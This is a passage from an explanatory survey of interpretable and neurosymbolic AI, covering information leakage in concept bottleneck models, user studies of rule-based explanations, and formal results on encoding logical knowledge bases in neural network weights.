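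Accuracy can fail to reveal leakage at all. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both predicted the attributes and the labels with 100.0% accuracy. Replacing every attribute score with its true value, 0 or 1, left one model's label accuracy unchanged and lowered the other's by 67 percentage points. Because the predicted attributes were already correct, the replacement removed only the gradations between 0 and 1, so the second model had relied on those gradations to predict the labels. Its training had given correct attributes, relative to correct labels, a tenth of the weight they had in the first model's training.

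Leakage is especially likely when the attribute list is too short for the task. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from attributes of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. Training can encode that information in the score for tumour grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly erase the information about spread.

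They measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted score $\hat{c}_i$ and the true attribute $c_i$ reveal about the label $y$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0, \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the attribute. With two equally common styles, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the true attribute removes 0.2 bits and the predicted score removes 0.5, the leakage is 0.3. Across eight datasets, the average leakage over all attributes correlated with the accuracy lost after correction, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, uses the same leakage score.

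When Parisini and colleagues removed some of the attributes, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when the final classifier was too simple for the task. The second result points to a drawback of transparent classifiers such as linear models. If the true relation between attributes and label isn't linear, joint training can distort the attribute scores to make up for it.

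*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a related test, which trains one simple classifier to predict the label from the true attributes and another from the predicted ones. If the second does better, the predicted attributes must contain information about the label that the true attributes don't.

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) ran a harsher test by shuffling the attribute labels among the training images and retraining the models. This made the attribute names meaningless, so a model that depended on their meaning should have done no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary model with yes-or-no attributes scored 1%, which is chance level. A "label-free" model, which learns graded attribute scores from a pretrained image-and-text network instead of human annotations,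 still scored about 65%, as high as with the correct labels. The test measures how accurate a design can be with meaningless attributes, so it may overstate how much the design leaks when the attributes are useful.

A leakage score near zero does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores between 0.05 and 0.11 for three designs and 0.0017 for a fourth, the energy-based model ECBM. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from the attributes, so the attributes do not explain its answer.

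### The price of yes-or-no attributes

Turning the scores into yes or no removes most of this hidden information, since 0.95 and 0.60 both become 1. Training the detector separately also helps, because the label errors never influence it. Parisini and colleagues describe models that do both as free of leakage by construction, and the leakage scores they measured did not differ significantly from zero.

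The guarantee can fail in theory. A detector that can't reliably recognize a pointed arch may learn that most Gothic-looking buildings have one and output "yes" for all of them. Its outputs would then predict the style better than the true attribute does, which counts as leakage under the formula. The measurements suggest this effect was small on the datasets tested, but nobody appears to have measured it on MonuMAI.

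In Park's experiments, using yes-or-no attributes instead of graded ones lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. On CUB, a set of bird photographs with 112 attributes and 200 species, the difference was only 0.3 points, within the variation between training runs. The graded models may have owed part of their extra accuracy to leakage, and their explanations could not have accounted for that part anyway.

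Park also found a way to recover the loss while keeping yes-or-no attributes. His model learns typical combinations of attributes, or profiles, and estimates how well each profile fits the image. It reached 72.4% on CUB, 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and 40.0% on CIFAR-100, and it stayed at or near chance in the shuffled-label test. The profiles also let a correction to one attribute change the others. If $\pi_k$ is the weight of profile $k$ and $L_k$ is the probability of the corrected values under that profile, the new weight is

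$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}.$$

Suppose two profiles fit a facade equally well. Pointed arches occur in 80% of buildings with the first profile and 20% with the second, and trefoil arches occur in 60% and 10%, respectively. The model initially gives a trefoil arch a 35% probability. If a user confirms a pointed arch, the weight of the first profile rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of a trefoil arch rises to 50%. The explanation may then mention a trefoil arch partly because pointed and trefoil arches usually occur together, so it could be wrong about an unusual building.

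*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues instead that some leakage is benign. If the attribute list is incomplete, an accurate model needs information from outside it, and some designs can carry this information and still respond well to corrections. This seems right about accuracy and corrections, but an explanation that lists only the named attributes still omits part of the reason for the prediction. Some researchers give the extra information a separate, unnamed channel, which at least shows that the list is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely so heavily on this channel that the named attributes hardly affect its predictions.

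### Correcting attributes by hand

An intervention test replaces predicted attributes with their true values and checks whether the answer changes as the rules or weights imply, as it should if the explanation is faithful. For Greybox XAI it always will, because a program recomputes the answer by adding up the weights. The test therefore can't fail, and it provides no information about the detector. It is more informative for models with graded scores, because those scores can carry information that the explanation doesn't show.

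In Park's experiments on CIFAR-10, correcting fifty attributes raised the accuracy of an ordinary yes-or-no model from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%. Some of this drop may come from the procedure, because the label-free model has no yes-or-no values to correct. Park instead replaced each score with the average score for training images with the same attribute value. The "true" values also came from an image-and-text network, not from people.

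Leaky models can also lose accuracy partway through the corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports pronounced dips for jointly trained models with graded scores. Models with yes-or-no attributes started lower and improved slowly, but reached high accuracy once most attributes were correct. With Park's profiles, accuracy improved much faster, reaching 96.9% after five corrections on CUB, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary yes-or-no model.

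Parisini and colleagues regard a poor response to corrections as a sure sign of leakage, but a good response doesn't rule leakage out. Their main example is the concept embedding model, which represents each attribute by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction only selects between the lists, and both can contain information about the label. In earlier tests, such models kept essentially the same accuracy on CUB after researchers removed up to 90% of the attributes. Training also includes corrections, and on two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that the list for the true value had become a better predictor of the label than the other. A correction can then improve the answer by selecting the more informative list, regardless of what the attribute means.

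Most of these experiments measure whether correcting attributes raises accuracy, which is a weaker test than checking whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. A stricter test would also set attributes to incorrect values and compare each new answer with the one the stated rules imply. A model that ignored a supposedly decisive attribute would fail this test, even if it was very accurate after correct values were supplied.

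The person making the corrections is also always right in the tests. Park simulated users who gave the wrong value 20% of the time and averaged accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections on CUB. His model averaged 82.3% when it treated every answer as correct, slightly below the 83.0% of the ordinary yes-or-no model. It averaged 93.7% when he gave it the error rate so that it could give less weight to answers that didn't fit the others, but real users' error rates are harder to know in advance.

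## Studies of people who use rule-based explanations

Symbolic explanations are meant to help people who can't read a network's weights, so the case for them depends partly on how those people use them. The 2019 proposal by Bennetot and colleagues reported no experiments. In 2021, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues wanted a model's explanations to agree with a human expert's, but they measured agreement with SHAP GED, which compares two graphs and involves no users. In 2022, Bennetot and colleagues also compared graphs and ran no user study. Their criterion of objectivity was meant to ensure that most members of an audience would understand an explanation in the same way, which only a test on people could confirm.

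van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, cite a review of 62 articles on explainable robots and software agents. Almost all the articles stressed that explanations serve a user need, but 41% did not test their explanations on users.

### Rules and examples as explanations of insulin advice

van der Waa and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 45 adults who did not have diabetes. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, with advice from a fictitious program that followed fixed rules. Some saw only the advice. Others also saw a rule, for example that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. A third group saw two past situations instead, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice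 had been right.

The first experiment measured understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants read 30 new ones, predicted the program's advice for each and named the factor that would decide it. The second experiment measured decisions. Its program was right only two-thirds of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For instance, the correct rules called for a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the program advised one only above 31. Participants learned during practice whether each of their choices was correct, then made 30 more decisions while seeing the program's advice and explanation.

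| Outcome | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding factor | Better | No significant difference |
| Predicting the advice in new situations | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling that one understands the program | Higher | No significant difference |
| Following the advice, right or wrong | More often | More often |
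| Choosing the correct dose | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People who saw rules could tell which factor mattered but were no better at predicting what the program would advise. This is probably because each explanation covered one situation, while prediction required people to remember the thresholds for six factors. Several participants also said that the explanations gave no underlying cause. The situations may also have been too easy, since people without explanations named the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

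Participants were poor judges of how well they understood the program. Their ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation (−0.007) with their success at predicting the program's advice. Many evaluations rely on such ratings. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable". It also lists a question with a checkable answer, namely which three factors most influenced a cancer diagnosis.

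Rule-based and example-based explanations both made people follow the advice more often, but neither made their decisions significantly better. The effect on following advice was fragile for rules, only just reaching significance (p = 0.049) after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one participant who had seen rules and followed the advice a third of the time. It was much clearer for examples. With about fifteen people in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences, so it doesn't rule out a modest improvement in decisions.

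*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) summarises another experiment, which had a more favourable result. Rules and examples both helped people and an AI system perform better together, and the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in this effect. People trusted rules more than examples when making decisions, but trusted examples more in proxy tasks, where they typically only predict the system's output. A developer who tests explanations only on a proxy task could therefore choose the wrong kind.

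An explanation that is easy to understand can mislead. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested lay people on explanations of models that predict diabetes from eight measurements, such as age, insulin level and body mass index. When the explanations were easy to understand, people inferred things that the explanations did not state. For example, someone who learns that a high insulin level raised one patient's predicted risk might assume that it matters as much for every patient.

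### Learned rules that helped and harmed players

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a stricter test of whether people can understand what a machine has learned. He asked whether they perform better after the machine teaches it to them, and he called a learner that passes this test ultra-strong. A weak learner only improves with data, and a strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) endorses Michie's test, arguing that a learned hypothesis is comprehensible if people can use it correctly.

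Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation as

$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{alone}},$$

where $C_{\text{explained}}$ is the average score on new problems of people who studied a machine's explanation, and $C_{\text{alone}}$ is the score of people who studied only examples. A negative value means that the explanation did harm.

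Participants played the Island Game, in which two players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different, which made it harder for people to rely on experience. A symbolic learning program, with no neural network, had produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its rule for two moves was to create two pairs while leaving the opponent none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free, and an opponent can block only one pair at a time. The rule for three moves had seven clauses, or if-then statements, when written out in full.

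The main comparison used 58 people recruited online whose initial scores were average. All practised on example positions and saw the correct moves, and half also saw the rules explained in words and pictures. The explanations made no difference for positions that could be won in one move. They improved scores on two-move positions (p = 0.028), but on three-move positions the scores of people who had seen explanations fell (p = 0.005).

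Ai and colleagues argue that the one-move rule could not help because it was no easier to apply than looking for the winning move. They argue that the three-move rule failed because it was too long to learn whole, and people who had learned part of it played worse than before. When participants described their strategies in writing, the online group had difficulty with more than two clauses of this rule, and a group of 13 students had difficulty with more than four.

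To explain these limits, Ai and colleagues treat learning as a search through possible sets of rules. With $m$ templates for clauses, $p$ basic predicates and at most $j$ conditions per clause, the number of possible sets of $n$ clauses is

$$B = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}.$$

In the Island Game, $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible sets by $4 \times 2^3 = 32$. There are 1,024 sets of two clauses, about a million sets of four and about 34 billion sets of seven. People surely don't check these sets one by one. Ai and colleagues also took the limits of two and four clauses from the same participants' answers, so the formula describes the result more than it predicts it.

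The trial also can't separate the effect of a rule's length from that of the problem's difficulty, because the positions with the longest rule required the most planning. Comparing a short and a long rule for the same positions would be a better test. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which Ai and colleagues attribute to familiarity with the game and the complexity of the explanations.

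### Explanations written by language models

Experts had to design the wording of the explanations in these early trials. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether language models could do this work. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the suspect gates into two equal groups, so that either result eliminates half of them. If $q$ is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the test is expected to provide

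$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit, while one that separates a single gate from the other seven provides about 0.54.

A symbolic program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models translated the rules into plain English. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 62 saw these explanations, 42 saw short ones written by experts, and 40 saw none. Ai and colleagues then tested everyone on circuits and on two related problems: finding a clog in a water system and finding a number in an ordered list. The explanations made no significant difference on any of the three.

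In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done best on their first problem, those with expert-written explanations scored higher on circuits than those with no explanation or a machine-written one. The machine-written explanations still gave no advantage. Because the researchers looked at several subgroups, another trial would have to confirm the benefit. They suspect that the machine-written explanations were too long, since the experts had stated only the central rule and the language models had written much more.

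Language models were also poor judges of explanations, rating machine-written ones above the experts' templates from earlier trials, including those for the Island Game. The models that wrote the explanations, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. Newer models might do better, but a developer would have to test their explanations on people to find out.

### Large knowledge bases and proof traces

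If people struggle with seven clauses, a knowledge base with thousands of rules may be no easier to understand than a large network. In the Island Game paper, Ai and colleagues report that chess experts had difficulty understanding the endgame decision trees that early programs learned. A later chess program allowed five to nine clauses in each definition, based on an estimate of short-term memory capacity. The game trials suggest that even that many may be too many for a newcomer.

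d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, accept that the objection may be true of the model as a whole. They reply that a knowledge base is still easier to understand in individual cases, because it provides a proof trace, a record of the steps that led to the conclusion. For Photo 1, the facade with the pointed arch, the trace consists of one fact and one rule, and it would be equally short if the knowledge base contained 10,000 other rules. A record of the activity in a network also shows how an answer came about, but its steps are calculations without names.

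This is a good reply for someone checking a single decision if the trace is short, but a conclusion often has many proofs. *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results* (2018) describes a system that uses rules to explain predictions of type 2 diabetes. For each patient whose diagnosis the model predicted correctly and the system could explain, the system produced an average of 41.7 rules, many of them redundant. A developer has to decide how many to show, and the choice can affect users' behaviour. van der Waa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied too much on the system when explanations contained too many factors, and too much on themselves when they contained too few.

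The reply is weaker for someone who has to approve the whole system. That person needs to know what it will do in new cases, and a proof trace explains only one case. The rules in the insulin experiment also explained single cases, and people who had seen 18 of them predicted the program's advice no better than people who had seen none.

### A clinician edits the rules for chest X-rays

Readable rules may also help experts correct a system. In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and extracted rules from its filters. The network was 96.2% accurate and the rules were 94.5% accurate. The two agreed on 98.2% of the X-rays.

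An experienced clinician then reviewed the rules. Two of the five filters responded to the area around the right collarbone, which is implausible because the fluid usually collects at the bottom of the lungs. Another had no recognisable meaning. The clinician removed all three and added two filters for the areas where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. Accuracy after the change was 94.8%.

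The difference from 94.5% is negligible. All these percentages match whole numbers out of 400, the number of training images, so Ngan and colleagues may have measured accuracy on X-rays that the network had already learned from. If so, the edited rules classified one more X-ray correctly than the original rules did. With so small a difference in accuracy, choosing between the two sets of rules required medical knowledge.

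A single case like this can show that an expert is able to replace implausible rules without an obvious loss of accuracy. With one clinician, one disease and no comparison group, it can't show how often such edits succeed or whether another clinician would make the same ones. The percentages measure only how well the rules perform, so they don't show whether a doctor who reads the rules makes better diagnoses.

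## Formal results on encoding a knowledge base in network weights

An expert who has corrected the rules extracted from a network may want the network to follow the corrected version. This requires encoding, which means building the content of a knowledge base into a network's weights, structure or training. Researchers have proved that particular sets of weights encode simple rules. The proofs stop applying once training changes the weights, which is one reason researchers have developed other methods.

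### Setting the weights by hand

In strong encoding, an engineer sets the weights so that the network computes the rules exactly. Take the rule "A and B imply C", where A might stand for a pointed arch, B for a trefoil arch and C for the Gothic style. Each letter is an atom, a statement that is either true or false. Each atom has its own neuron, a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function to the total. Suppose the engineer gives both inputs a weight of 4 and gives neuron C a bias, or added constant, of −6. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the output is

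$$c = \sigma(4a + 4b - 6), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

| Inputs | Total | Output of C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2 | 0.88 |
| Only one true | −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither true | −6 | 0.002 |

If a program counts outputs above 0.5 as true, the neuron follows the rule. Other rules need only different weights or biases. A bias of −2 gives "A or B implies C". Keeping that bias and changing B's weight to −4 gives "A without B implies C".

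When rules depend on the conclusions of other rules, larger weights make them more reliable but the network harder to train. If the next rule has two conditions that arrive as 0.88 instead of 1, its output with the same weights is 0.74. A third rule that depends on two such outputs gives 0.48, which counts as false. Weights of 10 and a bias of −15 keep the outputs near 0.99 however long the chain is. But the function σ is about sixteen times flatter there, so errors passed back through the neuron during training hardly change the weights behind it.

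### Computing one step of a logic program

A logic program is a set of rules that each have a single atom as their conclusion. A fact is a rule without conditions. If $M$ is the set of atoms that are currently true, one step of reasoning with program $P$ produces the set

$$T_P(M) = \{H : P \text{ has a rule } H \leftarrow X_1 \wedge \dots \wedge X_k \text{ with every } X_j \text{ true in } M\}.$$

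Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, work through a program with the rules C←A and C←B and the fact A. Suppose B and C start true and A starts false. Applying $T_P$ once makes A true because it is a fact, keeps C true because B was true, and makes B false because no rule has B as its conclusion. Applying $T_P$ again changes nothing, so the result is a fixed point. This fixed point, in which A and C are true and B is false, is the program's meaning.

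Their network for this program has a neuron for each atom and a hidden neuron, h, between the conditions and the conclusion. Every connection has weight 1. The bias is 1 for A and −1 for the other three neurons, and a neuron outputs 1 whenever its total is at least 0.

| | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
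| After three updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C switches off briefly because a signal takes two updates to travel from A or B through h. The network then settles on the same answer as the program.

These rules don't need the hidden neuron, but others do. Bader and Hitzler note that three-layer threshold networks can implement every program of this kind, while two-layer networks can implement only some of them. Consider a program that makes C true when exactly one of A and B is true. If C received A and B directly, with weights $u$ and $v$ and bias $t$, it would need $u + t \geq 0$ and $v + t \geq 0$ to switch on when only one atom is true, and $t < 0$ to stay off when both are false. Adding the first two conditions gives $u + v + t \geq -t > 0$, so C would also switch on when both atoms are true.

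C-IL²P, a system that d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha introduced in 1999, generalizes this construction. Its input and output layers both represent atoms, and its hidden layer has one neuron for each rule. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) gives two requirements for the weights. A hidden neuron must activate only if all the conditions of its rule hold, including any that require an atom to be false. An output neuron must activate only if at least one rule for its atom is active. One pass through the layers therefore computes $T_P$. Connections from the output layer back to the input layer let the network repeat this step until nothing changes.

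The theorem for C-IL²P covers every program of this kind for which repeated steps end in a fixed point. For each such program, there is a network whose stable states correspond exactly to the program's fixed points. Some programs never reach a fixed point, such as the one with the single rule "A if not A". Each step reverses the truth value of A, so a network that copies the steps will alternate forever. The theorem also takes the atoms as given, so it doesn't cover, for example, detecting a pointed arch in a photograph.

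### Why training can erase a rule

The proof for a strong encoding depends on particular weights. Ordinary training changes those weights to reduce errors on the examples, and its loss function contains no reference to the rule. With a standard loss for yes-or-no labels, an example with inputs $x_j$ and label $y$ changes the weights and the bias by

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\,(c - y)\,x_j, \qquad \Delta\text{bias} = -\eta\,(c - y),$$

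where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

The neuron described earlier has weights of 4 and a bias of −6. If an annotator labels a facade with both arches as not Gothic, training on this example with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the neuron's output for such facades from 0.88 to 0.66. A second such example lowers it to 0.42, so the neuron no longer encodes the rule.

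Training can also erase the rule when no example contradicts it. Suppose the training set has facades with a pointed arch but no trefoil arch, all correctly labelled as not Gothic, and no facades with both arches. The neuron already gives these facades a low output, but each one still slightly lowers the bias and the weight of the pointed arch. After about fifty of them, the output for a facade with both arches drops below 0.5. Most real collections would contain examples that push the weights back up, but rules are most useful for cases missing from the collection, where there are no such examples.

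d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, acknowledge this weakness. One would hope that training preserves a useful rule, they write, but there is "no mathematical guarantee of this". An engineer could keep the guarantee by freezing the weights that carry the rules, but training could then no longer correct a mistaken rule.

### Adding the rules to the training objective

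Soft encoding leaves the weights to training and adds a penalty, or a circuit on top of the network, that measures how far the outputs are from satisfying the rules. One version is the semantic loss. It treats each output $p_j$ as the probability that atom $j$ is true, and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of truth values that satisfy the knowledge base $K$:

$$L_{\text{rules}} = -\log \sum_{M \text{ satisfies } K}\ \prod_{j \text{ true in } M} p_j \prod_{j \text{ false in } M} (1 - p_j).$$

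"A and B imply C" is violated only when A and B are true and C is false, so the sum is $1 - ab(1 - c)$. If a network gives A and B a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.2, the sum is 0.352 and the loss is 1.04. Raising C's probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.08.

But lowering A to 0.1 reduces it just as much, so the network can reduce the penalty either by concluding that the building is Gothic or by no longer detecting the pointed arch. Labels for the arch would rule out the latter. Without them, the network may learn a reasoning shortcut, a solution that satisfies the rules and the available labels but gives the concepts the wrong meanings.

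Logic Tensor Networks, another form of soft encoding, use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic has several standard formulas for "and", and the choice affects how strongly training enforces a rule because it changes the degree to which the rule counts as true. For the original outputs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the rule is true to degree 0.2 if "and" takes the smaller of two values, 0.35 if it multiplies them, and 0.4 if it uses $\max(0, x + y - 1)$.

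Because training penalizes the network for violating the rules, it doesn't lose them the way it can lose rules encoded in hand-set weights. However, the network rarely satisfies the rules exactly, especially when they conflict with the data. Odense and d'Avila Garcez contrast this soft encoding, which starts far from the rules and moves closer, with a strong encoding, which starts out exact but can drift away. The better choice depends on how much a developer trusts the rules compared with the data.

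### Building a rule into the structure

Sometimes the structure of a network enforces a rule whatever its weights are. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call this hard encoding, and their simplest example is the softmax layer. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, as in the formula for building styles in a logistic regression, and a program then selects the most probable class. Apart from exact ties, the system returns one class and only one. For three classes this amounts to the rules

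$$Y_1 \leftrightarrow \neg Y_2 \wedge \neg Y_3, \qquad Y_2 \leftrightarrow \neg Y_1 \wedge \neg Y_3, \qquad Y_3 \leftrightarrow \neg Y_1 \wedge \neg Y_2.$$

No amount of training or data can change these rules, even where they are wrong. For example, a facade that builders altered over several centuries still gets a single style. The regression in Greybox XAI contains this small knowledge base, although Bennetot and colleagues never had to write it down.

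A network's structure can also enforce a rule approximately. Convolutional networks, the most common image networks before transformers, apply the same filters all over an image, so that an object should keep its label when it moves. In practice, most of these networks satisfy this rule only imperfectly, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense note. Few rules in a knowledge base about buildings correspond so conveniently to a network structure.

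### Hopfield networks and penalty logic

For some families of networks, researchers have tried to prove that every network corresponds to a knowledge base and every knowledge base to a network. Such a result, called an equivalence, would hold before, during and after training, so training would change which knowledge base the network represents.

The classic example, from a 1995 paper by Gadi Pinkas, concerns Hopfield networks, in which neurons switch on and off one at a time and the connection between any two neurons has the same weight in both directions. Each switch lowers a quantity called the energy or leaves it the same, so the network eventually settles. Penalty logic assigns a penalty for violating each sentence, and its models are the combinations of truth values with the lowest total penalty.

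This logic can handle the altered facade that has both a pointed arch and a Solomonic column. Suppose "a pointed arch implies Gothic" has a penalty of 3 and "a Solomonic column implies not Gothic" has a penalty of 2. With $p$, $s$ and $g$ for the arch, the column and the Gothic style, the total penalty is

$$E = 3p(1 - g) + 2sg = 3p - 3pg + 2sg.$$

This is also the energy of a Hopfield network in which the Gothic neuron has a connection of 3 to the arch and −2 to the column. If both parts are present, the penalty is 2 for answering "Gothic" and 3 for "not Gothic". The Gothic neuron receives a total input of $3 - 2 = 1$ and switches on. In ordinary logic, the same two rules and two facts would contradict each other.

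The rule "A and B imply C" has three atoms and the penalty $ab - abc$. Connections between pairs of neurons cannot directly represent the three-way product $abc$. Engineers can convert such penalties into pairwise terms, but d'Avila Garcez and colleagues say the conversion takes a lot of computation.

A network can also settle in a state that doesn't have the lowest total penalty. Suppose violating "A and B have the same truth value" carries a penalty of 2 and violating "A is true" carries a penalty of 1. The best state has both neurons on, with a total penalty of 0. With both off, the total is 1, but switching on only A raises it to 2 and switching on only B raises it to 3, so a network that starts with both off stays there. For this reason, Odense and d'Avila Garcez's proof that a Hopfield network encodes a knowledge base assumes that the network always reaches its lowest energy.

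### Graph networks and transformers

d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) also list equivalences for two modern families of networks, but the one for graph neural networks is wrong. These networks process nodes joined by links, such as places joined by roads. In each layer, a node combines its own numbers with a summary of its neighbours' numbers, and some versions add a readout, which is a summary of all the nodes in the graph. The incorrect equivalence is between networks that have a readout and $C^2$, a logic that uses only two variables but can count, as in "at least three neighbours are red".

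Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved half of this in 2020 by showing that such networks can express everything in $C^2$. Hauke and Wałęga (2025) disproved the other half in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, a few months before the list appeared. Their counterexample is a complete ranking, in which every node links to all the nodes below it. A formula needs three variables to state that a ranking is transitive (if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z), but a network can avoid this requirement by counting.

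*Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) shows that ordinary addition is enough for a graph network with a readout to recognize rankings, a property that $C^2$ can't express. A graph with $n$ nodes is a ranking exactly when it has $n(n-1)/2$ links and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ two-step paths. A ranking of three nodes therefore has three links and one two-step path, while three nodes linked in a circle have three links and three two-step paths. Because $C^2$ can't express this property, a set of rules written in it can't reproduce every graph network with a readout.

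Among properties that first-order logic can express, networks without a readout exactly match graded modal logic, a weaker counting logic. Funk and Kojelis showed that networks with a readout exactly match graded modal logic extended to count across the whole graph, provided each node has a limited number of links, as in molecules and road networks.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, translated transformers into first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which can express that a condition holds at more than half the positions in a text. Proving equivalence would also require translating every sentence of the logic into a transformer. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes that plain first-order logic is too weak for transformers with soft attention, the usual kind, and instead uses a quantifier for majorities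 of pairs of positions.

Li and Cotterell proved in 2025 that transformers that calculate with a fixed, finite set of numbers, as real computers do, have exactly the same expressive power as a logic of statements about earlier positions, provided every attention head can attend to the whole preceding text. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) restates this theorem.

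These results set limits on what a type of network can compute, but they are less useful to someone who wants an explanation. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out, a proof that a matching knowledge base exists doesn't necessarily provide a way to find it. A formula with as many parts as the network has weights would also be no easier to read than the weights.

### A definition of encoding

Strong encodings, penalties and equivalences use different notions of what it means for a network to contain a knowledge base. Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose a common definition, semantic encoding, with three components:

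- The encoding map $i$ assigns to each state of the network a set of interpretations, which are complete assignments of truth values.
- The set $X_{\text{inf}}$ contains the states in which the network settles, or to which it keeps returning.
- The aggregation function combines the interpretations from all those states, usually by taking their union or their intersection.

The result is the set of interpretations that the network represents:

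$$\mathcal{M}_N = \text{Agg}\big(\{\,i(x) : x \in X_{\text{inf}}\,\}\big).$$

Let $\mathcal{M}_L$ be the set of models of a knowledge base $L$, meaning the interpretations that make everything in $L$ true. The network is a neural model of $L$ if $\mathcal{M}_N$ is a nonempty subset of $\mathcal{M}_L$. It is a semantic encoding if, in addition, a statement is true in every interpretation in $\mathcal{M}_N$ exactly when it follows from $L$.

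The network for C←A, C←B and the fact A shows why the extra condition matters. It settles with A and C true and B false. In ordinary logic, "A", "A implies C" and "B implies C" don't determine whether B is true, so the network is a neural model of these statements but not a semantic encoding of them. The network does encode the logic program, because a logic program treats every atom without support as false. Description logic treats missing facts as unknown, so loading a description-logic knowledge base into this kind of network would change its meaning.

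### Why the encoding map needs limits

If any map from network states to sets of models is allowed, every network that settles in a single state encodes every consistent knowledge base. Declaring that this state stands for all the models of the knowledge base satisfies the definition without changing the network.

The same problem arises in philosophy. John Searle argued that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor, if one may freely choose which states of the wall stand for which steps of the program. A milder version affects the neuron with weights of 4 and a bias of −6. Its output is close to 1 only if both inputs are 1. The neuron therefore computes "A and B" if 1 means true, but "A or B" if 1 means false, because the output is then false only when both A and B are false.

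Most methods avoid this by fixing the map in advance. In the simplest arrangement, each atom has one neuron, whose value gives the atom's truth value. d'Avila Garcez and Odense suggest that a meaningful map should also be related to how well the network learns its data, but concede that nobody has yet found general conditions for this. A proof of encoding is therefore only as informative as the map it uses. If an engineer names a neuron "pointed arch" but it responds to grey stone, the formal result can hold even though the explanation is false.

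### The cost of rules about objects

So far each atom has been a single fixed statement. First-order logic has rules about all objects of some kind, such as "if x is left of y and y is left of z, then x is left of z". With one neuron per atom, the network needs a separate neuron for every pair of objects to which "left of" might apply. For 1,000 objects, that is

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ neurons}.$$

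The rule itself covers three objects at a time, so it has a billion instances, and C-IL²P would need a hidden neuron for each. If the language can also form infinitely many terms, such as "the successor of the successor of x", no finite network is large enough.

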